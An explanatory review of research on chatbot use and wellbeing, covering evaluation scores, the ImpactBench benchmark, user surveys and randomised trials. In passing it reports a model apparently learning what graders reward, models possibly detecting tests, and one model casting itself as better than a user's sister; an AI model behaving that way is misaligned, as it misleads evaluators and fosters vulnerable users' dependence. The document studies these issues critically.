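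People have to read real conversations to check whether the labels are right. For an earlier study of emotional use of Claude, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human judgements on conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting bugs. This is a sensible compromise, but people who report bugs may not talk to Claude the way lonely people do. Anthropic also noted that the categories overlap. A single conversation about trouble at work can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of serious burnout.

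A flag can be sensitive even after the conversation behind it is deleted. In the example above, storing the flags would create a list of 11,335 people marked as possibly suicidal, and 88% of the entries would be wrong. A team that needs only a total can delete the account numbers after counting them. If it wants to know how people are doing three months later, it has to keep the account numbers and should ask for consent first.

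Companies face the same choice when they want the assistant to notice danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on worrying things a person wrote in earlier conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. They scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. Unlike an error in a total, a mistake in a summary can change how ChatGPT treats a particular person.

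### Tests on difficult conversations

A company can avoid many of these problems by testing the model rather than watching its users. OpenAI does this with a set of difficult conversations based on real use. The model writes a reply, and an automated grader decides whether it breaks OpenAI's rules. A score of 0.9 means 90% of the replies were acceptable.

In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to 0.976 for the October version. The score for mental health, which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, rose from 0.273 to 0.926. These are large improvements for seven weeks, but that may be partly because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail independently on a random 10% of conversations.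 A test made only of the first model's failures would give that model a score of 0 and the second about 0.9.

OpenAI measured the October update in two other ways, and both gave smaller improvements:

| Reduction in bad replies according to | Compared with | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | GPT-5, August | 90% | 95% |
| Estimates from real use | GPT-5, August | 65% | About 80% |
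| Clinicians rating difficult cases | GPT-4o | 39% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with an older one, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that the automated scores overstate the improvement. OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad replies to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned what the graders look for. The update probably did improve the model, since all three methods showed improvement, but by less than the rise from 0.273 to 0.926 suggests.

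Later system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, show how much such scores depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days after the first addendum, lists the August model's emotional reliance score as 0.688 instead of 0.507. The model version was the same, so the test or the grading must have changed. On the same test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, slightly below the October model's 0.986. Its mental health score was also lower, at 0.883 compared with 0.944. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, the Instant version scored 0.995 for mental health and 0.938 for emotional reliance.

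The GPT-5.1 card also compares these tests with A/B tests on real users, and the two sometimes disagreed. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult cases for emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812) but better in the A/B test, a result in which OpenAI was highly confident. The difficult cases are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so a model can improve in ordinary use and still handle those cases worse. A team needs both results because the most vulnerable users may be the ones having conversations like that.

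Most of the A/B results were too uncertain to be very useful, because bad replies are rare and A/B tests are fairly small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. Before launch, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, then counted how often the new replies broke the rules. OpenAI predicted that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total. An ordinary A/B test would need roughly 390,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

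This method uses realistic conversations and exposes nobody to the new model. But because only the last reply changes, it can't show how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. A slightly warmer model might make no difference to any single reply and still lead to a very different conversation after an hour. OpenAI was also limited to conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and these people may differ from other users.

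Progress since then is hard to track with a single series of scores. In *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, thezvi saw no improvement on its mental health and emotional reliance measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests designed for users under 18, but it warns against comparing its scores with those from earlier cards because the rules, graders and test conversations keep changing.

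### ImpactBench

A company that writes its own tests decides what counts as good behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) offers an independent alternative. It compiles 809 criteria from 26 sets of tests, some existing and some submitted by outside experts. Of the criteria, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging people to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use.

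For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each in a version for a teenager and a version for an adult. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns with each of ten models, with a secret instruction to make the model fail, for example by demanding a definite answer or objecting to the last reply. GPT-5.6 Luna read each finished conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. This produced six conversations per criterion with each model, or 48,540 in total.

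The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. Their rates of avoiding undesirable behaviour varied much more, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, than their rates of showing desirable behaviour, which ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also the judge, had the two highest overall scores. This may be a coincidence, but the test is worth repeating with a judge from another company.

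On emotional dependence, the models avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 35.0% of evaluations, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided them in 59.7%. One simulated user complained that her sister had responded to her stress at work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash began by distinguishing its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed it to compare itself with her sister, it offered "100% focus" and called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation", which a test with only one message would have missed.

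Some of the worst figures rest on little evidence. The models met the criterion of not inviting the user to keep talking or come back in only one conversation out of 60 (1.7%). That criterion may be too strict, since offering further help is a normal way to end a reply. All ten models also failed every time on a set of criteria about interfering with people's plans, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check those criteria before blaming the models.

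The automated judge reportedly agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. The panel had 19 outside experts, but a majority verdict requires several experts to rate the same conversations, and they did this for only four of the 809 criteria. At nine conversations per criterion, the figure probably comes from about 36 conversations, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. Pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time on those four criteria, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where reasonable people disagree.

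Errors by the judge matter less here than they do for rare problems in real conversations. Suppose the judge is wrong one time in six in both directions. The correction used earlier then changes the observed rate of undesirable behaviour from 46.9% to about 45%. For a problem with a rate of only 0.15%, the same judge would produce more than a hundred false alarms for every real case. This is a strong practical reason to use difficult conversations, in which failures are common enough to count.

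ImpactBench's results can't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use. Reviewers thought that 71% of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, whereas most people don't spend six turns trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. ImpactBench is therefore better for comparing models and finding specific weaknesses than for estimating how many people are at risk.

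### From what the assistant writes to how the person fares

Both methods would probably miss Tom, the night-shift dispatcher. He talks about circuit diagrams and his divorce with an assistant that is patient and sensible, uses no pet names and never criticises his brother. The harm comes from when they talk and from the football he no longer plays, and he may not mention either. A classifier might label him as lonely, but it couldn't tell whether the conversations were making him lonelier.

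It is just as easy to mistake a helpful conversation for a harmful one. Someone who writes about suicide may phone a friend the next morning because the assistant encouraged it, but the transcript will still count as a sign of danger. Tests with simulated users provide even less evidence about what happens later, because they involve no real person whose life could get better or worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for people's agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous.

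A team could connect labels with outcomes by asking people for permission to label their conversations and surveying them about their lives at the start and three months later. It would need to invite a much larger share of flagged users than of other users, because a random sample of 10,000 people would contain only about 15 who were planning suicide, too few to learn from. Even among 400 flagged users, only about 48 would be real cases if the classifier were as accurate as the one in the example. The invitation shouldn't reveal the flag, since most flagged users would have been flagged by mistake. If people with a certain label fare worse than others who started out equally well, the label is a useful warning sign, though what it describes may not be the cause.

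Connecting test scores with outcomes requires an experiment. Researchers would randomly give people versions of an assistant that differ in one tested behaviour, such as whether it compares itself favourably with the user's family, and then measure their relationships and loneliness over several months. Doctors accept blood pressure as a proxy for stroke risk because many trials have shown that drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce that risk. Chatbot tests would need a similar record across many models. With only ten models, the correlation between test scores and users' later wellbeing would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant.

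## Do people who use AI more fare worse?

Several research teams have compared how much people use a chatbot with their wellbeing. Heavy users of Claude were doing about as well as light users. On Character.AI, people who came mainly for companionship were doing worse than other users, while frequent users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, were doing slightly better than occasional ones. These studies are observational, meaning the researchers did not decide who used the product or how much, so all of these results could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

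### How much people use Claude, and how

Anthropic's study of Claude users, published on 2 December 2026, compared people's answers in March with 28 days of usage logs, so the results don't depend on how well people remember their use. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, lists four measures of use: active minutes, active days, number of conversations and how long someone had been a user. All four were almost unrelated to life satisfaction, competence, self-knowledge and relationships.

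The links were stronger for what Anthropic calls intentionality, which is how deliberately people use AI and how much they feel in control of it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for.

| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with intentionality | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Competence | 0.21 | 4% |
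| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

Anthropic's main finding was that wellbeing was usually tied more closely to people's approach to AI than to the amount they used Claude. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) presented this link as causal, with a headline saying that the way people use AI "influences" wellbeing more than the time they spend on it. But wellbeing could just as well influence how people use AI. Someone whose life is in order may find it easier to use AI deliberately, and someone with nobody else to ask may open a chatbot without thinking.

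The comparison between "how" and "how much" is also a little unfair. People rated their intentionality and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could raise both scores but couldn't change the usage logs. The questions may also overlap, since feeling in control of one's habits is close to knowing one's own mind. That would explain why the link is strongest for self-knowledge. According to 凤凰网 (Ifeng), average intentionality was 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those over 65, and wellbeing also rose with age. A correlation that ignores age will therefore partly reflect these age differences.

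The near-zero result for usage is limited but fairly solid. With about 2,200 people, chance would usually shift a correlation by no more than about 0.04. Anthropic wrote its own wellbeing questions, and their reliability was mediocre (Cronbach's alpha between 0.60 and 0.69). But even at a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as about 0.08, which a survey of this size would normally detect.

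Some people may be using Claude too much, although 凤凰网 reports that the heaviest 1% of users were no worse off. In this sample, 1% is about 22 people, who would have to score roughly 0.6 SD below everyone else for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The average can also be zero when some people gain and others lose. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier use went with slightly higher life satisfaction and competence. If heavy use was bad for a similar number of other people, the two effects could cancel out.

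Confounding often makes a harmless product look harmful, but it can also hide harm. According to 凤凰网, the participants were active, paying customers. If the heaviest users tend to have well-paid, interesting jobs, they should be more satisfied than light users, so finding the two groups equally satisfied would be a bad sign. Just under 70% of participants said life was going well or very well, about the same as in the general public. That isn't very reassuring, because people who can afford a subscription might be expected to do better.

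### Resignation and lost skills

Anthropic also found that people who felt AI extended their abilities had somewhat higher wellbeing, while those who used it because they saw no alternative had lower wellbeing. One programmer missed writing code by hand but felt unable to go back now that everyone else used AI. According to 凤凰网, the difference at the top of the resignation scale was almost one point out of five for life satisfaction and 1.05 points for relationships. These gaps are large, but a person who is unhappy for other reasons will probably feel resigned about many things, including AI.

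In interviews, a quarter of people aged 18 to 24 said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. People most often mentioned writing code line by line, thinking independently and drafting their own texts. Those who reported such losses scored lower than others on relationships, self-knowledge and intentionality, but they didn't rate their competence any lower. They may have been rating what they could do with AI. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports that 69% of the new skills people described depended on AI. A competence scale will detect this kind of loss only if people rate what they can do on their own, and a practical test without AI would be better still.

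In the September follow-up, average competence had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, while the other three measures barely changed. Faisal reports a fall of 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, three times the average fall, though 凤凰网 attributes the 0.27 to a single item about building new skills. Growing use of Claude doesn't seem to explain the fall, because people whose use had increased felt slightly more competent than before. However, this only compares Claude users with one another. Many young people start a course or a job in September and discover how much they don't know, so young people who don't use AI might have shown the same fall.

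Claude also changed between March and September. According to 凤凰网, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies in the spring, but by September the rates were mostly below 1%. If those replies affected people at all, the March and September answers reflect experiences with two rather different products.

Outside researchers disagreed about the study's value. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that using validated scales would have been "fairly easy" and doubted that the results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest but said the findings matched his own observations. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the fall in competence, an unflattering result for the company. The more serious weakness is that 72% of the March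 participants are missing from the September results.

### Why people use Character.AI

AI companions are a better place to look for harm, because loneliness is one reason people use them. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States and analysed 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Overall, intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. But the 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had wellbeing scores 0.48 standard deviations lower than other users, a medium-sized gap. The gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves.

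The size of the companionship group depends on how researchers define it. When people described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner", including almost half of those who had given a main reason other than companionship. Among those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, and people who role-play a romance may not be looking for company.

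Part of the gap in wellbeing existed before people started using the chatbot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. The likelihood was about three percentage points higher for each standard deviation decrease in the size of their social network. People with smaller networks also disclosed more to chatbots, but they didn't use them more intensively overall. A small network is only one reason to want company, so the survey probably captured only part of this self-selection.

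The researchers found that people with small social networks had lower wellbeing whether or not they used chatbots for companionship. They found no sign that having few friends mattered less to those who did. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots make up for missing friends, although isolated users might have felt even worse without them.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Lonely people may use AI more, AI use may make people lonelier, or both may be true. A single survey can't separate these possibilities. Each effect in the table is the change in one variable, measured in standard deviations, that results from a change of one standard deviation in the other. In the table, other influences on loneliness are as strong as other influences on use.

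| What is happening | Effect of loneliness on use | Effect of use on loneliness | Correlation in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people use AI more | 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| AI use makes people lonelier | 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

The researcher would see the same 0.29 in each case, but the practical consequences differ. In the first case, taking the chatbot away would not make people less lonely. In the third, loneliness and use would each increase the other, and a product change that weakened either effect would help.

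AI use could harm people, or people who are already struggling could use AI more, and both would produce similar headlines. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. That could mean, for example, 13 people in 100 instead of 10. The extra three could have become depressed before or after they started using AI. OpenAI's comparison of users' feelings about ChatGPT with the content of their chats has the same limitation.

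### Character.AI users a year later

Surveying the same people twice can show whether AI use or loneliness came first. If use makes people lonelier, heavy users in the first survey should be lonelier in the second than light users who started out equally lonely. If loneliness drives use, lonely people should increase their use more than others.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. It measured three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them. The team, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Oxford, overlaps with that of the earlier Character.AI study.

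Habits tended to last. A person who was one standard deviation (SD) above average in intensity at the start was typically 0.43 SD above average a year later, and was also more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the share who described them in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

Early engagement did not directly predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for how people felt at the start. For all three kinds of engagement, the direct link was −0.03 or −0.04 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 439 people, the figure for intensity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.06, so the study doesn't rule out a small harm.

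Early use may still have had consequences, because the analysis also held constant how much people used chatbots a year later. If early use harms people by turning them into lasting users, that adjustment removes the harm from the direct link. Zhang and colleagues estimated this indirect route separately and found links of −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for companionship and disclosure. For intensity, the direct and indirect links add up to about −0.06, which would put a person who started one SD above average at about the 48th percentile for wellbeing instead of the 50th.

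The gap of 0.48 SD in the earlier survey is therefore a poor guide to how much companions lower people's wellbeing over a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one compares companionship users with everyone else and the other compares different intensities of use. Still, if a year or so of chatting had caused most of the gap, early companionship use should have predicted a noticeable decline, and it didn't.

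Even when researchers survey people twice, something that happens between the surveys, such as an illness, can change both use and wellbeing. They may also miss a short-lived effect. If a harm appears after a month and fades by the sixth, it will be gone when they return after a year. Suppose they surveyed Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, soon after his divorce and again a year later, when he had qualified as an electrician and made friends on the course. His heavy use would have preceded an improvement, so he would count as evidence that chatbots are good for people, even though most people feel better a year after a divorce anyway.

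The 743 people who never answered the follow-up are another concern, even though Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for who responded.

### Do companions replace time with people?

Zhang and colleagues think displacement is part of the explanation. In the follow-up survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link through time with people, a calculation known as mediation analysis:

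−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The results for companionship and disclosure were almost the same. According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between engagement and wellbeing. That seems too strong, because in-person interaction accounts for only about 30% of the total link of −0.08 for intensity, leaving a direct link of about −0.06. The direct link was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't make it zero.

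The bigger problem is that chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in this calculation all come from the follow-up survey, so it can't show which changed first. Suppose that low wellbeing makes people go out less, and that people who stay at home chat more. The calculation is then 0.14 × −0.17, which is also about −0.02. The data fit both explanations equally well, and the direction in the statistical model is the researcher's assumption. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier helps with people who were already unhappy then, but not with someone who became depressed three months before the follow-up, stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot every night.

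Displacement also means that time with people falls, but the analysis used only how much time people spent with others at follow-up, so it can't show a fall. Heavy users might have had quiet social lives for years. A stronger design would measure chatbot use in January, time with people in May and wellbeing in September, and adjust each for its earlier level. If heavy users in January spent less time with friends by May, and people whose contact had fallen were less happy by September, displacement would be much better supported than it is now.

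### More use and better functioning on Ash

The Ash results suggest the opposite. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Three of the four researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days they had left home in the past week.

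All four measures improved. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02, and people left home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83. The improvements ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers also asked whether people believed they had special abilities that others lack, a possible side effect of flattery, and found no change.

The study had no control group, so it gives little reason to credit Ash with the improvement. People tend to download a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, and many will feel better a month later whatever they do. If these users normally rate their lives at about 5.5 and signed up during a bad week, the whole rise in life satisfaction would be a return to normal. They also joined between January and June, when many people start going out more because the weather improves.

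People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions and for more minutes had slightly better scores at week four, after adjustment for their starting scores. Ten extra active days were associated with a life satisfaction score 0.27 points higher. Each measure of use explained only 0.58% to 1.15% of the remaining differences in functioning. Each explained somewhat more, 1.63% to 2.15%, of the differences in how strongly people felt that they and Ash were working towards shared goals, which is closer to satisfaction with the product than to wellbeing.

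The number of messages didn't predict functioning. Coming back regularly may help more than writing a lot, or people may write most when they feel worst. Either way, a team that tracked only messages would have reached a different conclusion from one that tracked active days.

Reverse causation could explain the Ash result as easily as it could explain the Character.AI results. Someone who is starting to feel better may have the energy to open the app every day, while someone who is getting worse may give up on it. Van Swearingen and colleagues could include only people who filled in the questionnaire at both the start and week four, so anyone who felt worse and deleted the app in the second week is missing. Those included were committed users, with a median of 19 active days out of 28 and about 84 minutes per day, although some of that may have been idle time.

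### Which explanation fits best?

The studies with company authors found little harm or some benefit, while the university studies found lower wellbeing among people who seek companionship from AI. Who paid for the research may partly explain this, but the products also differ. Ash is built to improve mental health, most Claude users aren't looking for companionship, and many Character.AI users are.

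Claude users did not fare worse the more they used it, and people who used Character.AI intensively had higher wellbeing than other users. These results fit poorly with the idea that AI use in general makes people much less happy. There is better evidence that lonely or distressed people seek out chatbots. People with small social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and in Anthropic's study, men who turned to Claude for emotional support rated their own competence lower than other men did.

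It is still plausible that loneliness leads people to use chatbots for company and that lasting use then makes them slightly lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* is compatible with such a cycle, but its main models of later engagement didn't include earlier wellbeing, so they don't show whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more. Any such cycle probably has a small average effect over a year, though the effect could be much larger for a few people.

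Ordinary use may also do some harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely. Such a small effect is compatible with Anthropic's near-zero correlations if the heaviest users also have advantages that keep them less lonely.

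## What have randomised trials found?

Random assignment removes most of the ambiguity in surveys, but a trial's result still depends on what the comparison group did. A chatbot might help people more than watching videos but less than seeing a friend. If everyone in a trial talks to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether chatbots are good or bad for people in general. The trials also differ in length and participants, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

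### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely straight afterwards. In their experiments, people typically talked to the companion for about 15 minutes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that this relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas's team also found temporary relief in a week-long study, and the effect seemed to come from feeling heard.

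This is reasonable evidence about how lonely people feel at a given moment, but someone can feel less lonely after fifteen minutes and still have nobody they could ask for practical help, such as a lift to hospital.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia looked for a more lasting effect. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot, text another first-year student or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini and followed principles from research on relationships. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

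PsyPost reports that the chatbot did improve students' mood after each session. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li's explanation is that people also need a chance to give support, which a chatbot can't offer.

After the trial, students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group. Ranking the options by continued use would therefore put the most helpful one first, but it would also put the chatbot above the journal, although the two had reduced loneliness equally.

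The comparison with a human partner was a little unfair to the chatbot. According to the review, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But memory may not matter much. When Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on past chats, people found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than a model that couldn't.

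In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or play word games alone for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants completed a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item social health scale four times. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health.

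A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD. Adjusting for people's starting scores might lower that difference to about 0.2 SD, but the trial would still usually miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers measured impact as the distance from the neutral midpoint of 4 on a harmful-to-helpful scale, so answers of 1 and 7 got the same score, and a greater impact could be either harmful or helpful. They didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so this pattern is also only a correlation.

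### Programmes for people in distress

The clearest benefits come from trials that used AI as a kind of treatment. PsyPost describes one in which 120 severely lonely students either followed a detailed plan for using Replika or went into a control group. The plan included regularly sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. Those who followed it became less lonely. The result is evidence for the programme as a whole, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from talking to Replika and how much from regularly reflecting on their feelings.

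The review also mentions a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app.

ReachMD reports larger effects from a 12-week trial that compared conversational AI with face-to-face therapy and a control group. Scores on the WHO-5, a five-item wellbeing questionnaire, ended up 9.16 points higher with AI than in the control group and 5.72 points higher than with face-to-face therapy. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the first difference is close to the 10 points that some researchers treat as clinically relevant.

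The anxiety results from this trial are odd, though. The AI group scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than the control group, so people who saw a therapist were about as anxious as people in the control group. One would expect competent therapy to do better. Perhaps they had few sessions, or the therapy didn't suit them. The comparison with the control group is more useful, and it favours the AI.

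These trials provide little evidence about ordinary chatbots, because a treatment programme has a goal and an end date, and it recruits people who have room to improve.

### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial so far found that ordinary AI conversations made people slightly worse off. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, and some of them also used AI. In the group that had the conversations, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate dinner alone more often.

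Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that there were 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time with friends and family in person. However, the AI group found their AI conversations more pleasant than the control group found theirs.

These harms may be very small. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the plan they registered before the trial, Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 completed responses would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile for loneliness. The consistency of the results is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people answered all the questions. Even the measure of "objective" isolation relies on people's own counts of their meals and meetings.

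The trial shows what happens when people who might not otherwise discuss personal matters with an AI start doing so every day. It can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about one's problems daily. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and keeping a diary could do the same. A third group that wrote about the same topics without AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

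Dunn, who worked on the Canadian trial, also co-wrote a longer study without random assignment. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling less connected on the broader measure predicted more chatbot use later.

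### Voice, text and topic

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a trial comparing different ways of using ChatGPT. For 28 days, 981 people talked to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

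The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version of October 2025, they found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four. The original version, from March, had reported several significant effects, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text.

Those earlier results came from an analysis that held daily usage constant, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.35. Someone who talks for six minutes is therefore an ordinary user in the voice group but an unusually keen one in the text group. Comparing people with equal usage thus compares different kinds of people, who could differ in loneliness even if voice had no effect.

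The lack of an effect is fairly good evidence against large differences between modes. People's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness at the end, which makes the comparison more precise. With about 327 people per mode, the trial would usually have detected a difference of around 0.11 SD between two modes. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

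People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in all conditions. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. A bad month, for example, could have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier.

The link with loneliness was also weak. In the March version, usage one standard deviation (SD) above average was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 SD. The link with emotional dependence was stronger, at about 0.14 SD. Most people used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

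Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw a little less of other people. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Smokers often describe this, as do people who check their phones every few minutes. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether a warm, relationship-seeking AI could affect its users in the same way.

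The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtracted to weaken it. This gave them five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Each of the 2,028 people in the main trial talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British political issues.

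After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so people tired of the warmth about as fast as they got used to the coldness.

The results for wanting were different. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended, which they call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It grew over the month in all groups, but faster with those versions. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at the end of something pleasant rather than a deepening attachment.

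Growing attachment isn't necessarily bad. In a good friendship, attachment deepens as the novelty wears off, but friends usually come to understand each other better as well. In this trial, people's sense that the AI understood them and was connected to them fell by 1.7 points a week, and by more with the warm versions.

Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from a month of these conversations. They compared people in the main trial with the 1,506 who had only one conversation, which was the closest they came to comparing AI use with no AI use. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 SD. They also found no sign that the attachment had damaged anyone's emotional health after four weeks.

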